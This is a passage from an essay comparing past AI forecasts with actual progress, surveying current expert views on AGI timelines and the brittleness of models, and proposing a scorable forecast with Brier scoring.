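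Benjamin Todd, who writes about AI, found the same bias in his own forecasts and in most other people's. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) cites a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers. Their median date for AI solving a famous open problem in mathematics, such as a Millennium Prize problem, was about 2054. In September 2026, OpenAI's system apparently solved Navier–Stokes, one of the Millennium Prize problems, although Todd notes that formal validation could take several years. He had given such a result a 7% chance by the end of 2027.

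A panel run by the same institute was too cautious about software. METR, which tests AI systems, measures a model's "time horizon", the length of task, in human working time, that it can complete at a given success rate. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) describes a survey that opened in April, when the horizon at 80% success was 1.5 hours. Before the survey closed in May, a new model had almost reached the horizon the experts expected for the end of the year.

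Some forecasts also erred in the other direction. *AI 2027*, by Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and colleagues, is a detailed scenario of very rapid progress. In *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the scenario's pace, an estimate they later revised to about 75%. The 421 people in a survey that Epoch AI helped to analyse did best. Most expected human-level AI soon, yet their median forecasts for benchmarks were mostly close.

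| Forecast | Expected | Actual |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters in 2022: Olympiad gold by 2025 | 2.3% chance | July 2025 |
| AI researchers in 2024: a famous open problem in mathematics | About 2054 | Apparently September 2026 |
| Todd in 2025: score on FrontierMath, a set of very hard problems, by the end of 2026 | 32% | 94% by September 2026 |
| Expert panel in 2026: 80% time horizon by the end of 2026 | 3.4 hours | 3.1 hours by 8 May |
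| Survey of 421 people: FrontierMath at the end of 2025 | 40% | 40.7% |
| The same survey: Cybench, a test of computer security skills | 62% | 82% |
| The same survey: SWE-bench Verified, a test of software repair | 88% | 80.9% |
| *AI 2027*: pace of measurable progress | 100% | About 75% by July 2026 |

Benchmark scores belong in the same category as named failures, because developers know exactly what the test contains, or at least what kind of thing, and can work towards it. None of the questions in this second table covered how often a model would fail on cases that nobody had prepared it for, so the table doesn't contradict the record at the top of the section, where claims of general robustness repeatedly proved wrong.

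Earlier evaluations of forecasts show a similar split. *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament* (Prieto, 2023) found that forecasters had underestimated benchmark progress and overestimated other indicators. Levermore (2023) compared experts' 2016 forecasts with later developments and judged that writing and programming had advanced faster than expected, while game playing and robotics had advanced more slowly. But revenue, like benchmark scores, has exceeded expectations. The survey's median forecast was that three leading AI companies would reach $16 billion a year in revenue by the end of 2025. They reached $30.4 billion, so customers were evidently finding the systems useful despite their lapses.

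In the 2022 tournament, individual forecasters did no better than a formula that extended the current trend, which is a good reason to trust measured trends over confident intuition. Being right about benchmarks has also not so far shown who is right about longer-term questions. Forecasters in the tournament who were accurate over the short run did not share any particular view of the long run. Epoch AI similarly found that forecasters who expected human-level AI before 2030 scored about as well on 2025's questions as those who expected it later.

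### What prominent forecasters expect now

In June 2025 the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel explained in an essay why he did not think artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI with the full range of human abilities, was right around the corner. He called the models' inability to keep learning on the job a huge bottleneck. On 13 November 2026 he announced that he had changed his mind. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, Patel (2026) expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and the best experts in every field by 2030. AI's rapid progress in mathematics persuaded him, because he thinks AI research resembles the parts of mathematics at which models excel, in that both reward persistence and a talent for connecting distant ideas, and both have answers that a program can check.

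Patel avoids several of the old mistakes. He doesn't say how much data will be enough, and he expects the gains to come from faster research rather than from size alone. He also openly acknowledges that AI's abilities are still uneven. Eleven days later he called GPT-6 "narrow intelligence" that can solve Millennium Prize problems but "can't be my video editor".

Patel risks letting one ability stand for all the others, because he expects AI to gain expertise in every field by way of AI research. He answers that research produces general methods, as it did with the transformer. This is a serious argument, but his forecast of the pace is weaker. He expects automated research to make as much progress in one year as separates GPT-3 from GPT-6, about six years' worth. The best measurement he cites is METR's finding that Anthropic's progress on well-defined tasks was twice as fast as a year earlier,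 mostly because of its use of AI. That is a real acceleration, but nobody has yet measured one close to sixfold.

Kokotajlo goes further in Patel (2026), *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, a conversation published on 27 November. He thinks it slightly more likely than not that AI research will be fully automated in 2027, and expects limitations such as the need for enormous amounts of data to "melt away relatively quickly" after that. He gives a date for the automation but no way to measure whether the limitations have gone, so only the first forecast can be scored. By his own grading, his last detailed scenario predicted faster progress than occurred, but was closer than most of the cautious forecasts.

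Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, disagreed with him in the same conversation, though less than Patel had expected. Erdil gives about a 20% chance that AI will surpass every human expert before 2029, and his median date for full automation is 2040. He doubts that better AI can keep speeding up AI research for long while the supply of computation and real data stays roughly fixed. In April 2025 he had told Patel that AGI was about three decades away. *Summary of Epoch's AI timelines podcast* attributes that earlier view partly to AI's uneven abilities, because Erdil thought acting independently might be a much harder problem than specialised skill. If "AGI" and "full automation" mean roughly the same thing to him, his date has moved about fifteen years earlier in nineteen months.

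Erdil does not call any failure permanent, and he made two predictions for 2027 that outsiders can check. By then he expects AI that can beat any video game on Steam, the largest online shop for computer games, and AI that can control robots to do simple physical jobs like folding laundry at about human speed. These are the two areas in which Levermore found experts had been too optimistic. Steam sells many thousands of games, and the games forecast would be wrong if AI could not beat even one of them. It is therefore a better test of general robustness than most benchmarks, provided that people agree on a list of games and on what counts as beating them.

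Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who now runs his own laboratory, attributed the problem to learning itself. In his Dwarkesh Podcast interview of 25 November 2025, he said, "These models somehow just generalize dramatically worse than people." The episode's title refers to a move from an age of scaling to an age of research. He described a model that introduces a second bug into a program while fixing the first, then brings back the first while fixing the second. He did not believe that a hundred times more scale would transform things, but he expected that in 5 to 20 years somebody would find a method that learns as well as people do.

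His diagnosis fits the record well, and he doesn't say "never". But he gives no measure of how much worse models are at generalising, so nobody can tell whether the gap has narrowed since he spoke. The jump in SimpleBench scores over the following year is consistent with either answer.

The researcher Andrej Karpathy, who coined "jagged intelligence", was similarly measured a month earlier. The title of his interview on the same podcast put AGI a decade away, and its subtitle was "The problems are tractable, but they're still difficult". Drawing on five years at Tesla, he described a "march of nines", in which getting from 90% reliability to 99% takes about as much work as getting from 99% to 99.9%. In a review of the year that December, he connected jaggedness to training on tasks with checkable answers, which makes models improve sharply at tasks close to those.

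If each extra nine of reliability took a constant amount of work, that would be better than the progress some models of learning give for adding data at random. In one version of Zou and colleagues' theory, doubling the data removes about a fifth of the error, so each extra nine takes 1,000 times as much data. Karpathy's engineers presumably did better because they looked for failures and fixed them. His view therefore depends on how quickly people can find the remaining failures.

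At Google's developer conference in May 2025, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, described something close to a test for AGI. He said that a system worth calling AGI should be so consistent that a team of experts would need a couple of months to find an obvious hole in it, while one person could find a hole in the systems of the time within minutes. He expected AGI just after 2030. In December he added that scaling would be at least a key part of such a system and possibly all of it, a claim so broad that almost any outcome would fit. Search time is a much better test because it measures general robustness directly, and the half a dozen failures Marcus found in under an hour give a rough starting point for 2025. Somebody would still have to define an obvious hole and say how many people may look for one.

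Expectations about a single subject can split in the same way. Epoch AI's *AI math capabilities could be jagged for a long time*, an interview with the mathematician Daniel Litt, discusses whether AI could ever solve a Millennium Prize problem. AI appears to have solved one since then, but Patel's essay quotes the philosopher Toby Ord's view that there is very little evidence of AI asking powerful questions or finding new fields of mathematics. AI's mathematical ability may therefore have become more uneven as it grew, as the interview's title suggests, but the apparent solution still counts against forecasts that the hard problems were out of reach.

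### The case that this time is different

Today's optimists have measurements of progress that Lenat lacked for Cyc. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) reports that METR's time horizon at 50% success has doubled about every seven months since 2019, which is more than a threefold increase each year. The paper also notes that once AI passes an expert level on some task, it doesn't fall back. Since simple trends have matched or beaten individual forecasters, extending the time-horizon trend for a year or two is reasonable.

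Known failures also disappear much faster than they used to. Machines failed on Bar-Hillel's sentence for decades and on Alexander's image prompts for three years. Patel recalls that in 2023 a model could not reliably add four-digit numbers. Two years later models were winning gold medals at the Olympiad, and in 2026, by his account, one solved a Millennium Prize problem in 88 hours.

The most important difference may be that AI can now help look for and repair faults. Anthropic reported that its model Claude led more than 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August 2026, up from under 1% in February. If AI systems can search for failures before release, they might find ones that no one foresaw before any user encounters them.

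A simple calculation shows how much this could matter. Suppose that each new model adds b kinds of failure to those left over from the last one, and that testers find and fix a fraction f of the total before release. The number F that reaches users settles where

F = (F + b)(1 − f), so F = b(1 − f)/f.

If each release adds 100 new kinds of failure and uncaught ones carry over, testers who catch half of the total each time will eventually leave about 100 for users to find, compared with about 11 if they catch nine-tenths. Models would still be imperfect, but surprises could become rare even if nobody found a cure for brittleness.

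### The case that it is not

The calculation assumes that every failure is equally easy to find. Suppose instead that the testers cannot detect five of the 100 new kinds of failure. Those five remain, and each release adds five more, until some general improvement happens to remove them. AI testers may well have such blind spots, because they resemble the models they test. Three companies' models all described taut plough chains as slack on every attempt, so none of them would have been much use for checking the others.

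Results in mathematics can make AI look more reliable than it is elsewhere, because a proof checker can catch mistakes independently of the model. No such checker exists for judging whether travel advice is sensible or whether a model has correctly identified what is in a photograph. Even physical tests can fail to confirm a repair, as Waymo found when its cars kept passing stopped school buses after a correction.

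METR's trend has limits as well. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* points out that it covers mainly software and research engineering, and that on this measure AI is still catching up with professionals, who routinely sustain far longer tasks. A 50% success rate is also an odd standard for judging brittleness, because the horizon can double every seven months while models still fail half the time at the new length. The 80% horizon is more reassuring and is also rising quickly, but models still fail one time in five at that length.

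Optimists have predicted general robustness for about forty years with very little success, and each time they had a good reason to think that what had been missing was now available. That history is a reason to doubt current forecasts, but a weak one against a measured trend, because most of the earlier forecasters had no measurements. On balance, the optimists' case is strong for tasks where a program can check the answer, but unproven where a person has to notice that something is wrong.

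### A forecast that could be scored

*AI 2027* was easy to grade because it included many numbers. Annual surveys now collect such predictions in advance, and AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* invites anyone to record their expectations for benchmark scores, revenue and public opinion. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* recommends questions that come due in 6 to 24 months, soon enough for forecasters to learn from the result. The same approach could work for brittleness. A forecast made in December 2026 and due on 30 November 2028 might look like this, with illustrative probabilities.

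| Part | Forecast | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Named failure | A model on public sale will fail no more than two of the 136 families in the November 2026 version of Humanity's First Exam, by the every-time score | 80% |
| General robustness | The same model will make no more than five serious errors on 1,000 new everyday requests | 40% |
| Effect of scale | Of two models that differ only in size, one ten times as large as the other, the larger will make at most half as many serious errors on those requests | 30% |

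The current best model fails about ten of the families, so fixing the named failure is achievable. To test general robustness, an independent group would draw the requests at random from those that consenting users had sent to AI systems in October 2028, after the company had stopped changing the model. A serious error is one that would mislead a competent adult or, if they acted on the answer, harm their health or lose them time or money. Three judges would decide by majority, without knowing whether a model or a person had written the answer. The model could decline up to 50 requests, because unlimited refusals would let it pass by refusing everything, and allowing none would encourage guessing.

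A model that makes serious errors on 1% of requests has a 37% chance of getting through 100 requests without one, so it would often pass a small test by luck. On 1,000 requests, it would make about ten serious errors. If the test allowed at most five, the model would pass only 7% of the time, while a model with an error rate of 0.25% would pass 96% of the time.

Costa found that much of the record of AI progress was hard to compare because benchmark versions and test procedures had changed, and that a few sources supplied most of the record. The group running the test should therefore publish the model's settings, its definition of an error and a set of marked examples in advance, and a second group should repeat the test. Both groups should also run the test on today's models, because nobody knows how often those models make serious errors on a random sample of requests. The limit of five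 is a guess until somebody measures that rate.

The row about scale needs a company to supply two models that differ in size but were otherwise trained the same way. If no company does, that row is void and the other two still count. Success on those two would be evidence that models had become less brittle, but not that size was the reason.

A forecaster can also earn partial credit for sensible doubt. The Brier score squares the difference between the probability and the outcome, counting an event that happens as 1 and one that does not as 0, so lower scores are better. Someone who gave general robustness a 40% chance would score 0.36 if it came true and 0.16 if it did not. Someone who was certain of it would get the best possible score, 0, if it came true and the worst, 1, if it did not.
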